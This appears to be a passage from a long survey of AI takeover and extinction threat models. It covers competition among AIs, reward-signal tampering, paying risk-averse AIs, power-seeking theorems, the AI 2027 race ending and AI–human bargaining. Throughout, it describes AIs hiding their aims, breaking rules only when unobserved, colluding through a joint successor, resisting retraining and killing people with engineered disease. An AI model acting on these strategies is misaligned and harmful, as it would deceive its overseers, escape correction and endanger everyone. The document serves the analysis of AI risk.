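*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts that everyone would lose power if AIs were faithful. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful states. Honest AI advisers could warn them, and a group that small should be able to agree on limits. A slow process would also leave time to respond. This objection is strong if AIs really do serve their owners, but much weaker if they are indifferent, because an indifferent adviser has no reason to warn anyone.

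The sociological objection is that people would resist much sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, for example, people have lost both their income and their votes by the time they protest, and the only result is that they are killed. Real voters and workers might act while they still had both. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself set off major social conflict, so he doesn't conclude that the future is safe.

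*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that depending on AI doesn't automatically mean losing control, since people often delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. For example, a country that has let machines take over its farmland can change course while it has stored food and a government that can order the panels removed, but it may be too late once either is gone.

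### Why AIs that would rather spare people might not

Competition could kill people even if every AI preferred them to live. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares humanity to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some residents sincerely defend the monkeys, but others care only about their own growth and security. Residents who cut down the forest could outcompete defenders who leave it alone.

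Christiano's claim that conflict among AIs is the likeliest cause of extinction rests on the same problem. Suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding, their industries double every month, and protecting Earth would delay an AI by a month. If only one of them waits, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival, and its share of the total falls from 50% to 33%. Suppose also that each AI counts one point for every percent of industry it controls and five points if people survive, and that people survive only if both AIs hold back. One AI's score is then:

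| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 55 | 33 |
| It races | 67 | 50 |

Each AI scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 50, and people die, although each AI would have scored 55 if both had held back. If the AI with more industry could then destroy the other, both would have even more reason to race.

An agreement would solve this if each AI could check that the other was keeping it. Both would wait a month and keep equal shares, and the delay would barely reduce what they could eventually own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that cooperation is easier when the same parties meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other for cheating. That works less well in a race that one side can win outright, since the loser may never get a chance to punish the winner.

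*On Eating the Sun* reaches a similar conclusion about the Sun, predicting that AIs will use it whether or not they coordinate. AIs that coordinated would act like a single agent and might be cautious about steps that are hard to reverse, while competing AIs would have a strong reason to turn the Sun into machines quickly. Coordination removes the pressure to race, but it doesn't make indifferent AIs care about people, so they could still agree on how to divide up the Earth.

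Greenblatt argues that competition between AIs would override a slight concern for people only if protecting them took a substantial share of an AI's resources. Saving Earth's climate might take that much, because every AI would have to limit its growth. A shelter for people would take far less, and one AI could build it on its own territory without its rivals' agreement.

### Shelters and reserves

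Some regions would stay habitable longer than others. At 6 °C of warming, some people could probably still live outdoors and grow food in cooler regions, even as much of the living world collapsed. At 12 °C, they might survive near the poles and on high ground. They would not need an AI's help at either stage, provided that machines had not taken the remaining land. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, which supports a peaceful handover to AI, would not call a transition peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until it killed everyone.

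Once the average temperature approached 70 °C, or Earth lost its sunlight, most survivors would need sealed shelters with artificial light and temperature control. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, as Yudkowsky points out. Growing the food takes much more, because crops store only about 1% of the light they receive. A shelter for a million people would need roughly 10 gigawatts of light, about the output of ten large power stations. An AI with a solar swarm could supply this with a tiny fraction of its power, but a million people without outside industry would struggle to keep the equipment running.

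Dismantling Earth would destroy every shelter on it, so only people living elsewhere in space would survive. It would take over a hundred times as much energy as dismantling Mercury, which is a reason to start with Mercury, but the Sun gives out that much energy in about a week.

An indifferent AI would not hunt for survivors, so people in a deep shelter might outlive everyone on the surface. To last for generations, the shelter would need either its own supply of energy and spare parts or an AI willing to provide them, and it would have to be somewhere that mining and construction didn't reach. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes leaders waiting in a bunker while AIs compete fiercely above, then coming out to control what their own AIs have won. That works only if those AIs are still loyal. Otherwise the bunker would last only until its supplies ran out or the AIs used the land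 for something else.

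## An AI whose goal is limited, near or quickly satisfied

A paperclip maximizer can always use more resources, but many possible goals have a limit. An AI might want to make a thousand paperclips, finish a report by Friday or keep one greenhouse warm. Such an AI could care as little about people as the maximizer does, but it would gain almost nothing from their land or their bodies. Whether people would survive depends on the kind of limit and on how powerful the AI is.

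### Limits in amount, time and place

An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips needs only about a kilogram of steel for them, but it can never be completely sure it has finished, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. If it maximises the probability that the thousand paperclips exist, another round of checking is always worth a little, and it has no other goal that would give it a reason to stop. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, could avoid this problem. If 99% certainty were enough, it could make the paperclips, count them and stop.

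An AI that cares only about results by Friday has no use for a solar swarm that takes 31 years to build. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) makes a similar point about AIs that want only a high score on their current task. If the task consists of a few actions, taking over the world is not a practical way to score well. But a Friday deadline also gives an AI no reason to avoid harm that comes later, and a very capable AI might do a great deal before then.

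An AI that cares about only one place can still take materials from elsewhere. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, the agent values only its own factories and burns the region where people live. People are safer if the valued region can fill up. Suppose the factory region has three bits, all 0s, and the people's region has 100. The agent burns three of those 100 bits to turn the factory into 111, and then has no use for the other 97. In the model, the agent knows exactly what will happen, so it uses no bits to protect the finished factory. A real AI would have to think about storms, power cuts and people who might switch it off.

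### Guarding a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns which actions bring more of it. Training might produce an AI whose final goal is the reward itself. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that such an AI could leave people without the resources they need to survive, even though a computer can store a high number in a few bits.

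Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article for The Decoder, using an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The agent's experience so far doesn't show whether the reward depends on the box or on the camera image. To find out, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever and has no reason to improve the world.

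The agent also has to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Suppose its defences have a 1% chance of failing each century, and doubling the energy they use halves that chance. Ten doublings would reduce it to about 0.001%. The next doubling would reduce it very little, but the agent has no other use for the energy. Cohen says in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that the agent can always build an "ever-more-secure fortress". As it kept adding defences, people would eventually have no energy left to grow food.

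The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for its reward.
- It doesn't start out strongly convinced that the reward depends on the box.
- It plans rationally, and tests explanations when a test costs little.
- It cares about reward far into the future.
- It can interfere with its own feedback and gain enough power to protect it.
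- It would beat people in a direct contest.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses the objection that an AI trained with rewards might not want reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, so it could instead produce an AI that wants to solve problems or please its users. The interview also covers designs that the argument might not apply to, including agents that care only about the very near future and agents that imitate people. The fortress argument also assumes that more energy always makes the camera safer overall. A vast fortress would add risks such as overheating and accidents, and at some size it might be safer to stop building, though people could starve before it reached that size.

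Redwood Research expects reward-seeking AIs to be fairly safe while they are weak. Developers need few resources to satisfy them, and one copy of the AI might report another's misconduct to earn a reward. The danger grows as the AIs become more capable, because people are unpredictable and might stop rewarding them. Once an AI can easily take over, controlling its own reward may be more reliable than trusting people to supply it.

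### A deal or a takeover

Suppose an AI can either accept a deal that guarantees it 1% of all resources or attempt a takeover that has a 60% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Let the utility function *U*(*x*) measure how much the AI values ending up with a share *x* of all resources. The AI chooses the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

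With a linear utility function, *U*(*x*) = *x*, the deal is worth 0.01 and the takeover is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the AI attempts the takeover.

Now suppose *U*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−1000*x*), which rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1. The deal is worth 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995. The takeover is worth 0.6 × (1 − e^(−1000)), or about 0.6. This AI accepts the deal, because 1% of all resources gives it nearly everything it wants.

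| Utility function | Value of the deal | Value of the takeover | Smallest sure deal it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.01 | 0.6 | 60% of all resources |
| √*x* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 36% |
| 1 − e^(−1000*x*) | 0.99995 | 0.6 | 0.09% |

Diminishing returns alone are not enough to make a small deal attractive to an AI; its utility has to level off very early. An AI with a square-root utility function values each extra unit less than the one before, but it still attempts the takeover.

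The example also assumes that people are certain to pay. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance of payment, the deal is worth about 0.5 and even the quickly satisfied AI attempts the takeover. Once the payment is large enough to satisfy it, the AI compares the chance of being paid with the chance of winning.

### Paying risk-averse AIs

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AIs to be risk-averse, as a backup in case their final goals turn out wrong. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average payoff in exchange for more certainty. For example, it might choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI that wanted paperclips could still be risk-averse, and people could pay it to cooperate.

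Their utility function is *U*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly it is satisfied. In their main example α is 0.01, a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and the AI sees a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*w*)) > 0.5

A payment of $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future income by 10% a year. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day's work by a superintelligence would be worth much more than that. By contrast, MacAskill said in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that an AI with linear utility and an even chance of taking over a quadrillion-dollar world economy would want $500 trillion.

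They chose this function partly because an AI that follows it doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. Extra wealth shrinks the gap between each option's expected utility and 1 by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same. They also argue that the AI would have no obvious reason to abandon such preferences, because they are consistent and nobody could exploit them with a series of losing bets. An AI that is too risk-averse, however, might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success and give up a 51% chance of $394.

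*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes a related proposal for an AI that seeks reward. Developers would give it nearly the maximum reward for every task unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. They would first have to find out what the AI's preferences were. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two runs it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

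Both proposals accept that payment would fail with an AI that was almost certain to win. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill hope to pay AIs for safety research and for evidence of their own misalignment before they reach that point. A commenter in *Risk averse AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that cautious AIs might wait until they are stronger, while bolder ones might try too early, fail and give people a clear warning. Someone points out in reply that an AI might attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was more than 1%, so getting a warning this way would be dangerous.

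Current models are much less risk-averse than the plan requires. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a gamble's average payoff in exchange for certainty at the lowest stakes, and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, while two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral. By comparison, an AI that accepts 1% in the deal-or-takeover example gives up more than 98% of the resources it could expect on average from a takeover.

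*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training the character of models with 9 to 31 billion parameters made them risk-averse, also in unfamiliar settings. Forethought reports that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. These results are encouraging, but developers can't safely test the most important case, in which a model has a real chance to take over.

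### Whether modest AIs would stay modest

Yudkowsky doubts that people can rely on unambitious AIs. In his essay about sunlight for MIRI, he gives three reasons.

A satisficer, an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough, might build a powerful maximizer to do its work. That could even be the plan that takes the least effort. A satisficer doesn't have to choose this plan, but the possibility is a weakness. It is less of a problem for an AI that maximizes a quickly saturating utility function, because such an AI does prefer some good plans to others, and creating a successor that might take its resources would lower its expected utility. It could still build helpers that shared its goal, and they might put unlimited effort into guarding what it had.

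Yudkowsky also argues that an AI's goals may have a hundred components, and that one unlimited component is enough to make it want all the Sun's energy. The deal-or-takeover example can test this. Give the saturating function 99% of the weight and a linear function the other 1%:

*U*(*x*) = 0.99 × (1 − e^(−1000*x*)) + 0.01*x*

The deal is now worth about 0.990 and the takeover still about 0.6, so the AI accepts the deal. It would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 99%. If the linear part had a tenth of the weight, the threshold would fall to about 90%. So an unlimited component doesn't make an AI reckless if it adds little value even when the AI has everything. But Yudkowsky is right about an AI that is certain to win, because its limited desires no longer deter it and the linear part gives it a reason to take the rest.

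His remaining reason is that developers would keep building AIs. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Even if that company stopped, others would continue. He adds that training on harder problems makes AIs more tenacious, and compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn.

However, an AI can be tenacious without having unlimited ambition, as Stockfish is when it plays relentlessly for a goal confined to one game. Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk-averse AIs could be just as useful as others. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and pay them in ways that encourage bolder trades with the fund's money. Developers might therefore keep modest AIs that worked well. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when applied to the whole industry, because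 one ambitious AI could take over even if every other AI were modest. Developers could also make their own AIs more ambitious by accident. Redwood Research warns that developers who repeatedly train against the misbehaviour they notice may select for AIs that hide their aims and plan further ahead.

### Whether AIs would seek all the power they could use

Critics of instrumental convergence question whether even an AI with ambitious goals would try to take everything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

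- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI might find power useful but decide not to seize it because of the harm to people.

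Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, but an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can interpret an instruction sensibly, but its answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

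Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that this might not lead them to disempower people. Getting rid of people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires more specific assumptions about AIs' goals.

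These criticisms are a good reason not to infer from "power is useful" that "AIs will take all of it". They are less reassuring if an AI gives people no weight. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values, but an indifferent AI might have no values that favour people. It could still hold back because its goal was limited or a takeover was too risky.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

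Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent could collect from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and doesn't have to involve control over people.

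The theorems work by counting how many ways of assigning rewards favour each action. Suppose a far-sighted agent can either shut down for good or stay on and later settle permanently in state A or state B. It chooses the path to the state it values most. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and shutdown has the highest value in only two of them. If the agent could instead settle in any of 99 states by staying on, shutdown would have the highest value in one case out of 100. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one action leads to at least the same range of options as another, and neither set of options can be reached any other way, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

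Thorstad shows that the model's prediction depends heavily on which states it includes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 1,000 states and the agent had 99 others to choose from, the best state would be in Dreamland in 1,000 cases out of 1,099. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the Dreamland states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will value.

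The values an AI gets from training also aren't random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. To predict an AI's behavior, researchers need to know which goals its training is likely to produce.

The theorems establish that, in environments where shutdown removes options, avoiding it is the best policy for most reward functions, counted this way. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also tend to gather resources at others' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results beyond perfectly optimal agents to many decision procedures that designers can point at different goals. That answers the objection that no real AI is optimal, but it doesn't show which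 goals training will produce, or that an AI would need to disempower people to stay switched on.

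## An AI that kills in order to take or keep power

An AI may kill people who could stop it from taking or keeping power, even if it bears them no ill will. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a widely read scenario, describes in detail how this could happen at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AIs take over its research and soon far exceed human ability. In the "race" ending, which Kokotajlo et al. thought more likely than the alternative, OpenBrain sees signs that its AI is misaligned but presses on because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and the AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

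### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Agent-4, OpenBrain's main AI in late 2027, has a mix of drives instead of one clear goal. Roughly, it wants to do impressive research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve and extend the power of its many cooperating copies. OpenBrain also trained it to be honest and harmless, but it acts that way only when it is useful. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. None of these goals requires killing anyone. In the podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that the team gave this kind of goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, since any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

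Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people have nuclear weapons and most of the world's physical power, and they might still manage to switch it off. Starting to colonise space a few years later would lose it only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, while a failed coup might stop it for good. So it waits, giving excellent advice, trading favours with politicians, and breaking rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will notice.

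The AI stays inside the company instead of trying to escape. Lifland explains that a few leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind the AIs still inside. People would also unite against the AI if they noticed it had escaped. An AI that stays can gain influence over the company first and then over the government.

People remain useful for about another year. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AIs direct human workers in building factories. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. The robot economy at first depends on goods from the human economy but gradually becomes self-sufficient. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander treats self-sufficiency as the turning point, writing that a misaligned AI could move against people once it had automated enough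 of the economy to survive without them.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate a peace treaty that delights the public. Each country replaces its AI with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the two old AIs. Most people now live on a generous basic income and have almost nothing to sell to the robot economy. Consensus-1 could already overpower them, but it waits because delay makes success more certain.

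By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much in the way. It kills most of them with biological weapons and the few survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans, along with the genomes of plants and animals. Consensus-1 also creates human-like creatures that sit in imitation offices and approve of everything it does, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

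In this story the AIs take power without killing anyone. They rely on good advice, lobbying and the rivalry between two governments, and people lose their last plausible chance of control more than two years before the AIs attack. The AIs wait that long because people could fight back. By 2030 people are mainly an obstacle to industrial expansion, and the AIs kill them at least as much for that reason as for power.

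Lifland said in August 2026 that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thinks sparing people would slow the industrial build-up only a little, since the AI could, for example, move everyone to Antarctica. He has no firm view on how long the AI would wait.

He also now expects a closer race between companies. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. A misaligned AI would then have less time to wait safely, because a rival's AI might expose or overtake it.

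### When killing would pay

An AI's reason to kill for power depends on how much of a threat people are, how much it still needs them, and whether it has an easier way to make them harmless. In a simple example with invented figures, an AI values its power at 100 points and would lose all of them if people defeated it. It can leave people alone, guard them or try to kill them. The table gives its expected loss from each choice, counting the chance of defeat, the resources it uses and the labour it gives up.

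| | Leave people alone | Guard them | Kill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that needs people to run its power stations | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Self-sufficient AI with a narrow lead | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| AI with overwhelming power | 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |

The first AI can't kill everyone without destroying itself, and an open attempt to control people would provoke them, so it does best by cooperating. The second AI no longer needs people but could still lose to them. Guarding them would use 5 points of resources and leave a 10% chance of defeat. An attack would lose it only 2 points of labour and have an 8% chance of failing, so the AI attacks.

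For the third AI, killing people is still the best option, but by only a millionth of a point, so even a faint preference for their survival would outweigh it. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion.

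A weaker AI may therefore kill more people than a stronger one. It might also kill some people to control the rest. Christiano expects that weak AIs could make threats and carry them out to force people to back down. In the scenario *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, an AI releases a deadly disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. An AI in that position may kill a great many people while still needing the others alive.

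In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that an AI might also kill fewer people to keep human supporters during the transition. He thinks the takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. He guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

An attempt that fails could be as deadly as one that succeeds. An AI might kill people by releasing a disease and still lose the war. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would see an advantage in mass killing. If ten rogue AIs each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. Greenblatt points out that measures against these early attempts could save many lives even if an AI eventually took over.

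### Whether people could build a rival

People with no army might still threaten a superintelligence by building another one. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be strong enough to cause the first one trouble. The first AI could try to watch everyone and shut down any attempt to build a rival, but people would do their best to evade it. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them or building everything to withstand whatever AI they might create.

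The researcher Carl Shulman replied that permanent policing would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and the same guards could run people's homes and infrastructure. He expects that this would use little energy compared with people's bodies, and would require only more copies of machines the AI already had everywhere else.

The strength of this reply depends on how much the AI already controls. Suppose the guards used a kilowatt per person, about ten times what a human body runs on. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 trillion watts. An AI that had captured the Sun's output would need only about one part in 48 trillion of it. But the same power would be a heavy burden for an AI that had only just become self-sufficient, since it is more than 40% of what humanity uses today.

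An AI in that early period could save effort by guarding chips instead of people. Chip factories and large data centres are few and hard to hide, and people would find it very hard to build a superintelligence without them. Soares's argument is therefore strongest during the short time when people still have working data centres and the AI can't yet seize or destroy them all.

Shulman's reply shows that people's ability to build a rival gives a powerful AI only a very small reason to kill them. But a completely indifferent AI would still kill them if that took fewer resources than policing them.

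### When a deal is better than war

War harms even the winner, so two enemies can often do better by making a deal. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model of this idea to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. The political scientist James Fearon used the model in 1995 to explain wars between states.

Suppose that AIs and people are in dispute over a stock of resources. Let *p* be the AIs' chance of winning a war, and let *d* be the fraction of the resources that a war would destroy. If they fight, the average shares are

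AIs: *p*(1 − *d*)

People: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose the AIs have a probability *p* of winning a war against humans, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything. By fighting, the AIs can expect *p*(1 − *d*) and humans can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace saves a fraction *d* that the two sides can divide. Both prefer a deal to war if the AIs' share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of everything, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both do better with any deal that gives the AIs between 40% and 60%.

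People's bargaining position gets much worse as the AIs get stronger. If the AIs have a 99.9% chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1% of the resources, they will accept no less than about 99.8% of them. The remaining 0.2% could still be enough for everyone to live on, if the AIs kept their word. Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs vastly stronger than people, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills.

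### Why a deal might fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AIs put their chance of winning at 80%, while people put their own at 70%. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, the AIs expect to get 64% of the original total by fighting, and people expect to get 56%. Neither side would accept a deal that gave it less than that, and the two shares add up to 120%, so no deal can satisfy both. With these losses, the two sides fight if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. If war would destroy more, the estimates could add up to more before the two sides fought.

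Goldstein expects AIs and people to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. An AI's test scores don't reveal its chance of winning, and there have been no earlier wars between AIs and people to learn from. Some weapons would affect only one side, since a disease can kill people but not software. Each side also has a reason to bluff. People who think of AI as just a tool might not realise that they need to bargain, and would in effect put their own chance of winning at 100%.

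Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose AIs have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90% chance next year, and that war would again destroy 20% of the resources. People can expect 56% of the resources if they fight now. If they wait, the AIs can demand at least 72% next year, which leaves people with no more than 28%. The AIs could promise to accept less, but nothing would force them to keep that promise once they were stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack first, and AIs that expect this have a reason to attack before people do.

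Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before its rival could grow stronger. He thinks the problem could be worse with AI, whose abilities might improve suddenly. Some of the things in dispute would also be hard to share because they affect bargaining power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

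Distrust could also make a war deadlier. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side has reason to hold back only if it thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes limited their fighting by settling on obvious rules, such as not crossing a border or not using a type of weapon. AIs might have no cities or civilians of their own, in which case an agreement to spare cities would protect only people.

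AIs may find it easier to trust one another. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs avoid a war by designing Consensus-1 to carry out their agreement, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. People can't redesign themselves in this way, or check what the AIs have really agreed. The same method that prevents war between AIs could therefore help them unite against humanity.

### Trade as an alternative to a grand bargain

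Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. Companies own their AIs and can switch them off or retrain them at will. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI expects this, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

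A treaty against attacking would not solve this, because nobody could enforce it, and if one side destroyed the other, no victim would be left to sue. A legal right not to be shut down would not solve it either, because AIs would have no reason to believe that people would respect that right as the AIs grew more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then, for instance, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Courts can enforce a contract of this size, and each trade leaves both sides better off. An attack would end all future trade, so if that trade is valuable enough, both sides do better by keeping the peace.

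This gives an AI a reason for peace only while people have something it wants and could do it serious harm in a war. Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for moderately powerful AIs, and accept that a much stronger AI might neither need nor fear people. They expect the period of moderate power to last a long time because of comparative advantage. In *AI 2027*, it lasts only a year or two. The robot economy trades with people while it needs their goods, and uses that time to become independent of them.

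The AXRP interview includes another reason for AIs to respect people's property. The host, Daniel Filan, summarises an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, as arguing that AIs might worry about becoming obsolete. If they killed people and took their belongings, better AIs might later do the same to them. Lifland answers that intelligence has limits, so the most advanced AIs would eventually have no better AIs to fear. Filan thinks it might take ages to reach those limits.

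### When the killing would stop

An AI that kills only for power can stop once the survivors are harmless. People without data centres, advanced weapons or a way to organise might therefore be safe from attack, even if billions had already died. If the AI kept growing, the survivors would threaten it less each year, because its lead would widen much faster than a scattered population could recover.

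The number of survivors would depend on how much risk the AI accepts and how hard people are to find. In *AI 2027*, drones kill even people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The submarines are obvious targets because they might carry nuclear weapons. A family in a bunker poses little danger to an AI that controls the world's industry, but Consensus-1, the AI in the scenario, wants to be as certain as possible of keeping power, and the search takes very few of its resources. An AI that tolerated a little more risk, or had a better use for its drones, could leave such people alone.

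Survivors whom the AI spared only because they were harmless would still have no protection from its industrial expansion.

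## An AI that wants everyone dead

A hostile AI values people's deaths for their own sake, so even harmless survivors would not be safe from it, though they might be safe from an AI that kills only to win. Most researchers think a hostile AI is much less likely than an indifferent one, although films often portray takeovers by hostile AIs.

### What changes when death is the final goal

Before a takeover, a hostile AI would have the same reasons as any other power-seeking AI to behave well, hide its aims and wait until it could win. It would start to act differently from the others after it won.

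Suppose a thousand harmless people live in a remote valley. Their land would add a billionth to the AI's resources, but finding and killing them would use up a millionth. An indifferent AI would leave them alone until clearing the valley took fewer resources than the land would add. An AI that kills for power would weigh the resources used against the tiny risk of them threatening it one day. A hostile AI would kill them if it valued a thousand deaths at more than a millionth of its resources, even though it would gain almost nothing else.

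How long the AI kept searching for survivors would depend on exactly what it wanted. If every death counted equally, an AI that had killed 99.99% of people would have achieved 99.99% of its goal. If it also had other aims, it might stop once the remaining deaths were no longer worth the effort. But if it wanted there to be no people at all, it would have achieved nothing until the last one died. It would then have a reason to stop people from ever returning, so it would destroy any brain scans like the ones that Consensus-1, the AI in *AI 2027*, stores of its victims. It could also never be certain that it had found everyone, so it would always have a reason to search again.

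If an AI's only final goal were to kill people, they could not make peace with it by giving it resources. Goldstein's bargaining model works because both sides want resources, which they can divide. This AI would want resources only as a means of killing, so giving it more would make it more dangerous. People could deter it for as long as they had a good chance of defeating it. But if it could kill everyone in a single attack, even certain destruction would not deter it, because it would have no reason to survive once everyone was dead.

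A hostile AI that also has other goals might accept a deal. Suppose it counts one point for human extinction and one point for each percent of all resources it controls. It would spare people in return for an extra 2% of resources. After a takeover, though, people would have nothing to offer that it couldn't take.

### The RAND study

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They studied how an AI might kill everyone and whether it could succeed, but not whether it would try.

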